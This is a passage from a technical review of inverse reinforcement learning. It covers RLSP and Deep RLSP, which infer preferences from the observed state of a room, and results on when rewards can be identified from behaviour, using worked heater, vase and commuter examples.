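For example, suppose the robot thinks Alice is equally likely to have started next to the vase, with the same two routes as before, or at the far end of the house, where no route passes the vase. At w = 0, the distant start always leaves the vase intact and the nearby start does so half the time, so the nearby start gets a weight of 1/3. Its gradient is 1/2 and the distant start's is zero, so the total gradient is 1/6. With the standard normal prior, the estimate is 0.16 instead of 0.40.

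Listing every past would be impractical, since five actions and ten steps already allow nearly ten million sequences of actions. RLSP gets the same result from one pass backwards through time and one pass forwards:

1. Work backwards from the present to find the policy under the current weights. For each state and time, also compute the total of each feature that Alice can expect to accumulate from then until the present.
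2. For every action in every state, compute g(s,a), the difference between the expected feature totals after that action and the totals expected before she chose.
3. Work forwards from the possible starting states. For each state, keep the probability p(s) of reaching it and a total G(s), which adds up the values of g along every past that leads there, weighted by the probability of that past.
4. Divide G(s₀) by p(s₀) to get the gradient, add the slope of the prior, and adjust the weights.

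The totals in step 3 follow the rule

G_t+1(s′) = Σ_s,a P(s′|s,a) π_t(a|s) [ p_t(s) g_t(s,a) + G_t(s) ]

so the algorithm never has to store a whole past. Shah and colleagues also derived the exact gradient for a single trajectory, including the correction for luck, because luck can't average out when the observer has only one state. They also tried a random walk over the whole posterior, similar to PolicyWalk, but it was slower and noisier.

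### Why effort counts as evidence

The inference depends on assuming that Alice is noisily rational. If she chose at random, the intact vase would be equally probable under every reward. If she always chose perfectly, the intact vase would rule out that she wanted to break it but could not show how strongly she wanted to protect it.

The observer also has to know how the world works. Dust shows why. Suppose Alice chooses among 100 activities, one of which is dusting the vase, and dust settles if she does anything else. Let d be the reward for a dusty vase. The probability of finding it dusty is

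P(dusty) = 99 exp(d) / (99 exp(d) + 1)

This is close to 1 for almost any d, so the dust reveals very little. With the standard normal prior, the estimate of d is 0.01. Now suppose the robot wrongly believes that vases stay clean unless someone spends time making them dirty, which would be one activity out of 100. It would then use

P(dusty) = exp(d) / (exp(d) + 99)

and estimate d at 0.97. It would conclude that Alice likes dust, from the same vase and the same prior. Shah and Krasheninnikov use a dusty vase as an example of something that happens without effort and would therefore happen under most rewards.

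The method also needs a short list of sensible features. Without one, the reward function that best explains any room would reward only that exact arrangement of objects.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP on small grids. Each grid had a true reward, a stated reward that usually left something out, and a final state produced by Alice. The inferred reward is usually high in the observed state, so a robot that maximised only this reward would often do nothing. They therefore had the robot maximise the inferred reward plus λ times the stated one, and tuned a similar trade-off for the methods they compared with RLSP.

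One of those methods followed only the stated reward, and another penalised any departure from the observed features. The third, relative reachability, penalised the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. In the first set of tests, RLSP knew where Alice had started.

| World | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
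|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete reward stated | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out of the reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

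The train runs along a track by itself. Its position is one of the features, so the robot penalized for any change immediately steps on the train and breaks it to stop it moving. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, because the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted, but it learns to avoid breaking the train.

In the apple world, the stated reward is zero, and the robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, and the robot continues harvesting. RLSP also infers a small reward for carrying apples and a penalty for apples left on trees, neither of which is in the true reward.

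The battery world tests whether a method can allow a useful side effect. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two batteries is already gone. The two penalty methods treat using the last battery as damage. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes batteries, because either would explain the missing battery almost equally well. The mistake does no harm here, since either preference leads the robot to use the last battery.

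RLSP fails in the last world because no sensible route from Alice's starting point went near the vase. The vase's weight stays near zero, as in the worked example, and the robot walks through it on the way to the door. When the researchers ran RLSP on the assumption that Alice could have started anywhere, the robot avoided the vase, because her shortest route from the purple door, for example, would have broken it. This assumption also removed a false preference in the first world, where RLSP had inferred that Alice liked carpets because her likely routes crossed them.

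The researchers designed these worlds to show the strengths and limits of RLSP, so the table is weak evidence of how often it would beat the other methods elsewhere.

### How long has she lived here?

RLSP also requires T, the number of steps that Alice has been acting. The effect of a wrong T depends on the inference. The earlier example had a vase on one of two routes. In a separate task, Alice can add an apple to a basket at each step, for a reward of θ, or do something else for no reward. The robot finds the vase intact and two apples in the basket. The estimates below use β = 1 and a standard normal prior.

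| Assumed number of steps | Cost of breaking the vase | Reward for each apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −2.95 |

The longer a vase has stayed intact, the stronger the evidence that Alice protects it, although the estimate soon levels off. But if she has picked only two apples in 100 steps, the robot concludes that she dislikes picking them, because she must have preferred to do other things.

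Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their grids. RLSP was unsure about most preferences when it assumed too few steps. When it assumed too many, it was still good at inferring what to avoid but worse at inferring tasks such as harvesting. Its inferences also got worse in the battery world, because if Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and hardly any reward explains that. The researchers conclude that a wrong T does no harm, because at worst the robot does as well as it would with the stated reward alone. That is a low standard, since the stated reward was deliberately wrong, and they acknowledge that the result may not hold outside their grids.

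### The state of a room as a choice

Jeon and colleagues fit RLSP into their general framework, which treats all behaviour as a noisy choice from a set of options. To apply the framework, an observer has to identify the options and translate each one into trajectories, which the reward function scores. For example, when someone switches a robot off, the options are "off" and "do nothing". "Off" translates into the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" into the path it was about to take.

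For a single observed state, the options are all the states that the world could have been in. Each state translates into the pasts that end there, all equally likely. This gives

P(s₀) = exp(β R̄(s₀)) / Σ_s exp(β R̄(s))

where R̄(s) is the average reward of the pasts that end in s. Jeon and colleagues call this almost the same as the original likelihood, but note that it takes the average inside the exponential, whereas RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts.

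After ten trips past the vase, the average reward is 0 for the intact state and −w for the broken one, so the framework gives 1/(1 + exp(−w)), just as it does after one trip. The estimate stays at 0.40 when it should rise to 1.00. In the dust example, it is 0.40 whether dust settles by itself or somebody has to put it there. Averaging removes the number of pasts that lead to each state, which is the evidence of whether a state took effort. RLSP's original formula therefore seems clearly better for this purpose.

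The framework is more useful for combining sources of evidence. If each piece of behaviour depends only on the reward, an observer can multiply the likelihoods. Suppose the robot finds the vase intact after Alice's single trip and heads towards it, and Alice then switches the robot off. If the vase is the only thing at stake, her intervention is another choice, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

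### Simulating the past backwards

RLSP keeps numbers for every state, so it can't handle a robot with continuously moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the sum over all pasts with samples. Most trajectories that begin at a random starting point never reach the observed state, so their method, Deep RLSP, begins at the observed state and works backwards. It uses two neural networks. The inverse policy guesses which action led to the present state, and the inverse dynamics model guesses which state that action started from. Each round then has three steps:

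1. Simulate backwards from the observed state for T steps and add up the features along the way.
2. From the states where those pasts begin, run the policy trained on the current reward forwards for T steps and add up the features again.
3. Raise the weights of features that were more common in the backward runs and lower the weights of those that were more common in the forward runs.

If the current reward favours breaking vases, the backward runs contain an intact vase and the forward runs break it, so step 3 makes breaking vases less rewarding. The weights stop changing when the two sets of runs match. The method leaves out the correction for luck, which takes a lot of computation and averages to zero.

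Another network learns the features, so nobody has to list them by hand. It encodes each state of the robot as 30 numbers, from which it can roughly reconstruct the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Lindner and colleagues trained this network mostly on random movements. They did not use a neural network for the whole reward, because a single state contains too little information to train one, and it might have learned to reward only that exact state.

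Small errors in the backward guesses build up. The researchers started with T = 1 and gradually increased it to 10, but raising it to 30 made the results worse. They also trained the backward models on movements from many starting points, which discards any knowledge of where the person began. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, for example, her likely flight depends on whether she started in New York or Tokyo, but Deep RLSP would not use that information.

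### When a simpler method wins

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots. They trained a policy on the true reward, recorded between one and 50 states from its behaviour, and gave only those states to Deep RLSP. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it on the true reward.

For comparison, they tried AverageFeatures, which skips the simulation and rewards the robot for having features like those of the observed states. They also ran GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, and gave it an action and the following state along with each observed state. Each cell in the table gives the average score with one state, then with 50.

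| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 / 339 | 6 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 4,504 | −288 / −54 |
| Half-cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 11,616 | −335 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, run ends after a fall | 3,274 | 68 / 72 | 99 / 65 | 991 / 501 |
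| Hopper, penalty for a fall | 3,363 | 1,850 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 2,078 | 990 / 508 |

AverageFeatures came close to the true-reward policy at running backwards and far outscored Deep RLSP. It also had a higher average score than Deep RLSP with the hopper when falling was only penalized. The recorded states include each joint's speed as well as its position, so a single state shows which way the robot is moving. A robot that tries to stay similar to that state will keep running, and simulating the past adds little.

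The scores are averages of only three runs and vary widely. For the half-cheetah running forwards, they are too uncertain to rank the two methods. Deep RLSP's average of 303 on the pole has a standard error of 299, about what one successful run and two failures would produce. The low hopper scores in the fourth row are partly due to the scoring. Deep RLSP's hopper did hop, but it tended to fall forwards and end the run, whereas GAIL's stood still or fell slowly.

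Simulating the past helped more in Shah and colleagues' grids. With hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved correctly in every world where RLSP had, and AverageFeatures failed in several. One of those failures occurred partly because the researchers had used the number of broken vases as a feature. That number was zero in the observed state, so AverageFeatures ignored it. Counting intact vases would probably have fixed this.

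Lindner and colleagues also chose two movements for which nobody had written a reward, balancing the half-cheetah on its front leg and making it take long leaps. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though the robot sometimes dropped to its feet or fell on its back. It needed 50 states to match the leaping closely, probably because a single mid-air state doesn't show how the robot took off. AverageFeatures reproduced neither movement. The researchers compared the movements by watching videos, since their attempt to measure similarity with a classifier was inconclusive.

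New policies trained on the rewards inferred for these two movements performed much worse than the policies learned during the search. The leaping became erratic, and the balancing robot fell over or did forward flips. The almond-pouring reward described earlier had the same weakness. For these movements, Deep RLSP was better at imitating behaviour than at finding a reward.

All the states came from trained programs, and the learning program controlled the same body as the one it learned from. In a blog post about the same work, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) point out that a household robot could not simply copy the policy inferred for a person.

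### Objections and the researchers' replies

The strongest practical objection is that RLSP requires an accurate model of the world, as the dust example shows. One reply is that how dust behaves doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a capable robot should be able to learn it. Shah and colleagues note that a robot can't learn how the world works from a single state, and suggest that it should learn by acting and revise the inferred reward as its model improves. But Lindner and colleagues had trouble training good backward models, and when they replaced their simulator with a learned forward model, the inferred reward and policy no longer worked in the actual environment.

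RLSP also attributes everything in a room to one person. In an office kitchen, ten people might all want clean mugs but each refuse to wash the others'. An algorithm that assumes a single owner would infer from the dirty mugs that the owner doesn't mind them. Lindner and colleagues agree that real environments result from many people constraining one another, and expect this to require new algorithms. Shah and colleagues see a possible advantage in having many people. People's goals differ, but most people want the vase to stay whole, so a model with individual tasks and shared background preferences might separate the tasks from the preferences.

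Some valuable things do not result from human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but nobody put it there, so RLSP would infer no preference for it. Shah and colleagues think this limitation hardly matters for a household robot but could be important for more capable systems.

The inferred reward can also conflict with what Alice asks for. If her room is messy because she has been too busy to tidy it, the room gives RLSP no evidence that she values tidiness. RLSP will tend to favour leaving things as they are, although she is probably giving the robot a job because she wants something to change. Adding the two rewards is a crude compromise, and the right λ is unclear when nobody knows the true reward.

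Shah and colleagues also tried a seemingly more principled method, a Gaussian prior centred on the stated reward. It performed about as well as adding the rewards, but it assumes that Alice's instruction resembles the preferences that shaped the room, when the point of the instruction is to change the room. They suggest two better options, but tested neither. The robot could ask Alice whenever the two rewards conflict, or it could split the inferred reward into the task she was doing and the things she was careful to preserve, and keep only the second part. The split would also stop a robot from picking apples when she had asked for something else.

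RLSP also assumes that Alice had just finished her task when the robot arrived. If the robot finds a half-painted wall and a ladder, it may infer that she wants the ladder in her living room. Shah and colleagues warn that seeing only part of a long plan could lead to bad estimates, but say they don't know how serious this would be in practice.

### Little direct follow-up

Few researchers seem to have developed the method further since 2021. The closest successor is *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), in which Chandra, Chen and colleagues try to explain how people interpret a single picture. They build on *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (2022), where Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger propose that people infer the thoughts of someone they can't see by reconstructing what that person did.

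Chandra and colleagues call RLSP highly sensitive to the number of steps it assumes. Their own method considers pasts of every length and assumes the picture could have been taken at any point on the way to a goal. If two equally probable paths pass through the square where the person is standing, one five squares long and the other 20, the picture is four times as probable if the person took the shorter one.

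The method extends paths backwards from the observed square, favouring steps that a noisily rational person would be likely to take. After each step, the algorithm ends the path with some probability and reweights the paths that continue so that the average stays correct. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had simulated paths forwards and discarded those that missed the observed square, which took over 300,000 samples per goal on a seven-by-seven grid. Working backwards gave comparable results with ten samples per goal.

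The method's inferences correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people on three kinds of puzzle. In the hardest puzzle, someone spelling a word with letter blocks leaves before finishing, and the observer has to guess the word and which blocks the person touched. With ten samples, the method's average error on this puzzle was still 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.99 for the forward method. The method has to check every candidate goal, and it infers only a single goal, not how a person weighs several concerns such as vases, carpets and time.

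Tidying robots put the same kind of evidence to more practical use. *ConSOR* (2023) describes a robot that looks at a partly filled pantry, infers that the owner sorts food by meal, and puts the remaining items where they belong. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) adds a dataset and a benchmark that also uses earlier arrangements by the same person. These robots learn from examples of how people organise things, so they don't need a model of what the owner did. But a robot that has learned only where objects go can't tell whether an arrangement took effort or came about by accident.

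Better sensors could make the past easier to reconstruct. According to *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026), an ordinary photograph is compatible with an unlimited number of past events, but thermal and ultraviolet images can show traces of recent contact. The paper reconstructs events and doesn't infer rewards, but RLSP could use the same evidence. For example, heat on a door handle next to the vase would suggest that Alice had been close enough to break it.

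## Which rewards the data can tell apart, from 2021

Suppose the observer has exactly the right human model and can watch a person for as long as they like. The person's behaviour would still leave the reward partly open. Random choice does remove one of Ng and Russell's difficulties, because an all-zero reward now predicts that the person picks every action equally often, which fits hardly anyone. But many other rewards still fit perfectly, and in 2021 two groups of researchers worked out which ones. (They took the person's planning rule as known. Without that assumption even the opposite reward fits, as Armstrong and Mindermann had shown.)

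### Does this person like warmth or the heater?

Every evening a person decides whether to run a heater. If they run it, the house is warm the next evening, and if they don't, it is cold. A warm house gives a reward of 2 each evening, and running the heater gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, running the heater is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 more than leaving it off, so the person runs it on 69% of evenings, whether or not the house is already warm.

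In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of changing a reward, called potential shaping, that never changes which policy is best. They wanted to give learning machines helpful hints without distorting the task. Choose any number h(s) for each state, and replace the reward with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. For the heater, take h = 2 for a warm house and 0 for a cold one.

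| House | Heater | Reward | Soft Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped soft Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | On | 1 | 13.34 | 0.8 | 11.34 |
| Warm | Off | 2 | 12.54 | 0 | 10.54 |
| Cold | On | −1 | 11.34 | 0.8 | 11.34 |
| Cold | Off | 0 | 10.54 | 0 | 10.54 |

Shaping lowers both Q-values in the warm house by 2 and doesn't change those in the cold house. The gap between on and off is 0.8 in both houses, before and after shaping, so the person still runs the heater on 69% of evenings. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in any environment, because it lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, h(s), and the softmax depends only on the gaps between Q-values.

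But the shaped reward describes a different person, who doesn't care about warmth and enjoys running the heater. Setting h = 4 for the warm house describes someone who dislikes warmth (−2) and loves running the heater (2.6). All three descriptions will fit the behaviour equally well, however long the observer watches this house.

### Every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a known β, shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. The proof is short. Under the soft model, ln π(a|s) = β(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and Q(s,a) is the reward plus γE[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives

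r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

so every reward that fits the behaviour has this form, with V as its own value function. To show that every reward of this form fits, put any numbers v(s) in place of V. Then exp(β(r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)])) equals π(a|s) exp(βv(s)), and because the action probabilities add up to one, summing over actions gives exp(βv(s)). So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, which means that v really is the value function of this reward and π is the behaviour it produces.

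Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free. In the heater example, the two free numbers are a constant added to every reward, which does no harm, and the trade-off between liking warmth and liking the heater. Economists already knew this, and Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who in 2002 proved an equivalent result for models like Rust's.

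Setting v to zero everywhere leaves the reward (1/β) ln π(a|s). For the heater, this is −0.37 for on and −1.17 for off. Like the reward built earlier from a language model's token probabilities, it only restates what the person does. Every behaviour, including mistakes, has such a reward, so a high likelihood is weak evidence that a reward describes what someone wants, even on new recordings from the same environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a family of policies, inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer as fitting those policies directly to the person's behaviour, however little data there is.

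The theorem also assumes that β is known. As with the commuter, doubling β and halving every reward does not change the person's behaviour in any environment, so none of the remedies below can determine the scale of the rewards unless the observer already knows the size of some reward.

### When the ambiguity does harm

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) count the data as good enough if all rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in the intended use. Recordings of a Boltzmann-rational person are good enough for computing the best policy in the same environment, since shaping never changes the best policy there.

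The table shows what the three descriptions of the heater's owner predict after each of two changes. In the first, the price of fuel rises by an amount worth 1 unit of reward. In the second, the heater breaks, so the house is cold the next evening whatever the owner does.

| Reward for warmth | Reward for running the heater | Runs it now | Runs it with dearer fuel | Runs it when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
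| 2 | −1 | 69% | 45% | 27% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 69% | 45% | 69% |
| −2 | 2.6 | 69% | 45% | 93% |

All three reward descriptions predict the same behaviour when fuel becomes more expensive, because the price change adds the same known amount to each and actions still have the same effects. Their predictions differ when the heater is broken. A machine that acted on either of the wrong descriptions would keep running the heater even though it produces no heat.

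The problem comes from the term γE[h(s′)], which the observer calculated for a working heater. Under h = 2, the switch gets a credit of 1.8 for leading to a warm house. When the heater breaks, the credit should disappear, but the observer has stored it as part of the reward for pressing the switch. Shaping would have been harmless here too if the credit had stayed attached to the warm house, as it does in Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which therefore holds in every environment. The observer can't tell from behaviour in one house whether the credit belongs to the switch or to the warm house.

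Letting the reward depend on the next state as well as the action doesn't solve this. Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour then reveals only the average reward over an action's possible results. In the earlier gamble on a fair coin, winning was worth 4 and losing −4. If the observer hadn't been told the prizes, 400 and −400 would fit equally well, and so would −4 and 4. If the coin later comes up heads 90% of the time, the gamble is worth 3.2, 320 or −3.2, depending on which of these rewards is right. More generally, wherever the results of actions have changed, one can pick any values for the actions in the new environment, and some reward that fits the old data perfectly will produce them. This problem disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, but the ambiguity from ordinary shaping remains.

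Pairwise comparisons would help. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare short fragments of behaviour and choose by the Boltzmann rule with a known β, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can happen. For example, one could ask the heater's owner to compare a warm evening with a cold one. People who never made a mistake would be less informative, since their answers would show only which fragment is better and not by how much. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and the fragments have to include single steps because comparisons of whole trajectories leave some shaping undetected.

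### People who know when they will stop

The theorem of Cao and colleagues applies to a person who acts forever. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same throughout, and found that the reward can be unique up to a constant.

In the heater example, suppose the owner is moving out and doesn't care what happens to the house afterwards. On the last evening, running the heater costs 1 and brings no benefit, so they run it only 27% of the time. We can infer the cost from that figure alone, then use the 69% on earlier evenings to infer the value of warmth. Someone who just enjoyed running the heater would have run it as often on the last evening as before.

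Kim, Shiragur and colleagues call a model weakly identifiable if behaviour reveals how the total rewards of different trajectories compare, and strongly identifiable if it reveals the reward of each action in each state, up to a constant. When the result of every action is certain and the starting state is fixed, maximum-entropy behaviour is always weakly identifiable, because a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Linear algebra can then show whether these totals determine the individual rewards. Consider a table with a row for each possible trajectory and a column for each state-action pair, where each entry counts how often the trajectory contains that pair. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards are unique if the table's columns are linearly independent.

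If a person's day always alternates between morning states and evening states, adding 1 to every morning reward and subtracting 1 from every evening reward changes no comparison between trajectories, so no behaviour can reveal the change. To rule this out, there has to be some time at which the person could be in any of the environment's states.

Randomness in the environment can remove even weak identifiability. In a counterexample from the same paper, every action sends the person to a random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The person can't influence which state comes next, so they choose at random, as they would if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to environments with random outcomes, provided there are enough different actions and the observer knows what the final state is worth.

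Few recordings of people have a clear end that the person knew about and planned for. One that does could do more to distinguish between possible rewards than recordings of many ordinary days.

### Assumptions that settle the matter

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Its known reward turns the problem into one that the observer can solve, as Kang shows. Write a₀ for the anchor and take β = 1. Since V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − ln π(a₀|s),

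V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀] − ln π(a₀|s)

V is the only unknown in this equation, which has one solution. The choice frequencies then give every other Q-value, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] from each one gives the reward.

The common choice is to set the anchor's reward to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, which is right as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, the choice can affect predictions. If we anchor "off" at zero in both the warm and the cold house, the equation gives V = 11.71 in each and a reward of 0.8 for running the heater. These rewards describe the person who doesn't care about warmth, and they give the wrong prediction for when the heater is broken. With the correct anchors, 2 when the house is warm and 0 when it is cold, the method recovers the true reward, but an observer who knew those numbers would already know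 how much the person values warmth.

Zurcher's buses are a better case, because replacing an engine removes the old one and so plausibly has the same reward whatever the old engine's mileage. If replacement is the anchor action, an observer who knows only that its reward is the same in every state can recover all the rewards up to a constant.

Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends only on the state, as Fu and colleagues did in the test with the disabled ant. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked, provided that each action's result is certain or that each state offers enough sufficiently different actions. Two states are linked if the person could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The alternating mornings and evenings fail this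 condition because no state could be followed by either a morning or an evening.

The heater example passes the test, but assuming a state-only reward still gives a wrong answer. Such a reward cannot penalise heating, so it values warmth at 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. This fits the 69% perfectly but predicts that the person will run a broken heater half the time, when the true figure is 27%. The data can sometimes reveal the mistake. If the person ran the heater more often in a cold house than in a warm one, no state-only reward would fit, because the benefit of a warm house tomorrow is the same in both. Cao and colleagues turn this into a general check, a set of linear equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward explains the behaviour, but it would not detect the mistake in this example.

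### Watching the person somewhere else

Collecting evidence from a second environment is safer because it requires assuming only that the reward is the same in both situations, not that it has a particular form. Suppose the observer also records evenings when the person knows the heater is broken. They run it 27% of the time, so the cost is 1, and the 69% with a working heater then implies that warmth is worth 2.

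Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if they differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in the discount factor. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plain version of the condition. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with a different h in each environment can produce the same new reward in both. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Paul Rolland and four colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to check. With n states, a single matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1, so that only the harmless constant is left undetermined.

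In a simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues gave their algorithm the exact policy of an agent with discount factor γ = 0.95. They ran it from six random starting points, and each time it found a wrong reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly. When they added the policy of a second agent with the same reward and γ = 0.25, the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Real people with such different levels of patience would probably also want different things, so varying the environment for one person seems more realistic.

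With limited data, the two environments also have to differ by a fair amount. Suppose the heater in the second house works 95% of the time instead of being broken. The person should then run it on 67.0% of evenings. If the observer measures 68.1%, the estimated value of warmth falls from 2 to 0.89 and heating appears to cost nothing. With the broken heater, a similar error (28% instead of 26.9%) only lowers the estimate to 1.94. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that even when the equations have a unique solution, they can be so close to redundant that small errors in the frequencies ruin the estimate.

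### Choosing the environment

If some environments reveal more than others, an observer who can choose should pick them deliberately. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can change the weight or friction of an object far more cheaply than it can pay a skilled operator for another demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for choosing among a fixed list of environments:

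1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is roughly right.
2. For each environment, compute how much the person's behaviour there would change if each combination of reward weights changed slightly.
3. Request the next demonstration where behaviour is most sensitive to the combinations that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.
4. Estimate the reward again and return to step 2.

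They prove that, after the first step, the loss from acting on the inferred reward in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. In an environment that isn't on the list, a further error can remain however many demonstrations there are, because it comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but not in any listed environment.

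In one experiment, the researchers generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states each, collected 100 simulated demonstrations, and tested the methods' results in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the loss in the worst of these.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some alike, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
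| Active choice after a first round of each | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier environment-design method (2024) | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Direct copying from one environment | 0.150 | 0.200 |

When the environments were all about equally different from one another, using several made the largest difference, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered more when some were nearly redundant. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from only one training environment transferred worse than a copied policy, although the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it transfers better.

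The version that skips the first step did best, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. In a second test, with 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where walls block every goal. The simulated expert wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that it has no preference among the other squares. The broken heater was informative for a similar reason.

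All the demonstrators were programs that followed the assumed rule with a known β, in environments small enough to solve exactly. Villin and colleagues leave larger environments and neural-network rewards to later work.

### Demonstrators who all fall short

The results so far describe the ambiguity that remains when the observer trusts a precise model of noisy choice. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop that model and keep a set of rewards instead of choosing one. For each demonstrator, the observer states a limit ε on how far the demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible. The feasible set contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

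Suppose there are three routes, A, B and C, whose rewards are at least zero and add up to 1. A is actually worth 1 and the others nothing. One commuter splits their evenings equally between A and B, and another between A and C, so each falls short of the best possible average reward by 0.5, and the observer knows this. If only B were worth anything, the second commuter would fall short by 1, which is more than the known 0.5. The first commuter's choices rule out C in the same way. Either commuter's choices alone would leave one of these wrong answers possible, but together they exclude both, even though neither commuter takes the best route more than half the time.

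Rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which make B the best route, pass both tests, and so does a reward of one third for each route. Without the noise model, the observer again faces Ng and Russell's problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The researchers add further criteria for choosing a useful reward from those that pass.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set never grows as demonstrators are added, and that it shrinks if a new demonstrator has a small enough ε and spends enough time on actions nobody has tried before. They also bound how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward left in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. A second bound does not require such a mixture, only demonstrators whose different failings rule out every badly wrong reward. They also construct datasets on which their own bound becomes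 arbitrarily small while maximum-entropy estimation, with a separate β for each demonstrator, keeps a fixed error. One reason is that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including mistakes many of them share.

The guarantees hold only if the stated limits are true. An ε that is too small may exclude the real reward from the set, and one that is too large excludes very little. Knowing how far someone falls short of the best possible normally requires knowing what they are trying to achieve, so the method suits cases where information about the shortfall comes from elsewhere, such as test scores or an operator's record.

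## The cost of assuming the wrong model of the human, from 2021

No human model is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how much the inferred reward changes when the person departs from the assumed rule. Researchers began studying this directly in 2021. The size of the change depends on which mistake the observer makes, how much data there is, and how wide a range of rewards the observer considers.

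### What biases reveal

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that many biases make a person's reward easier to infer than if the person were perfectly rational, provided the observer knows exactly what the bias is. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward can't be looked up to check the inference. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, optimists planned as if good outcomes were more likely than they are, and short-sighted people planned only a few steps ahead.

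In the first test, the observer had 64 candidate rewards and recordings of up to 30 actions in small random environments. It was scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward, so lower is better. For seven of the eight biases, the observer did better at some strength of the bias than with a perfect planner. The exception was feeling losses and gains unequally.

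Perfect behaviour is often the same under many different rewards, but the noisy commuter's choice frequencies showed the size of the gap between the two routes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments an observer can learn nothing from perfect behaviour about which candidate reward is true, but can identify it completely from exact Boltzmann choice probabilities.

They found the same effect with a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic and has one of four possible rewards.

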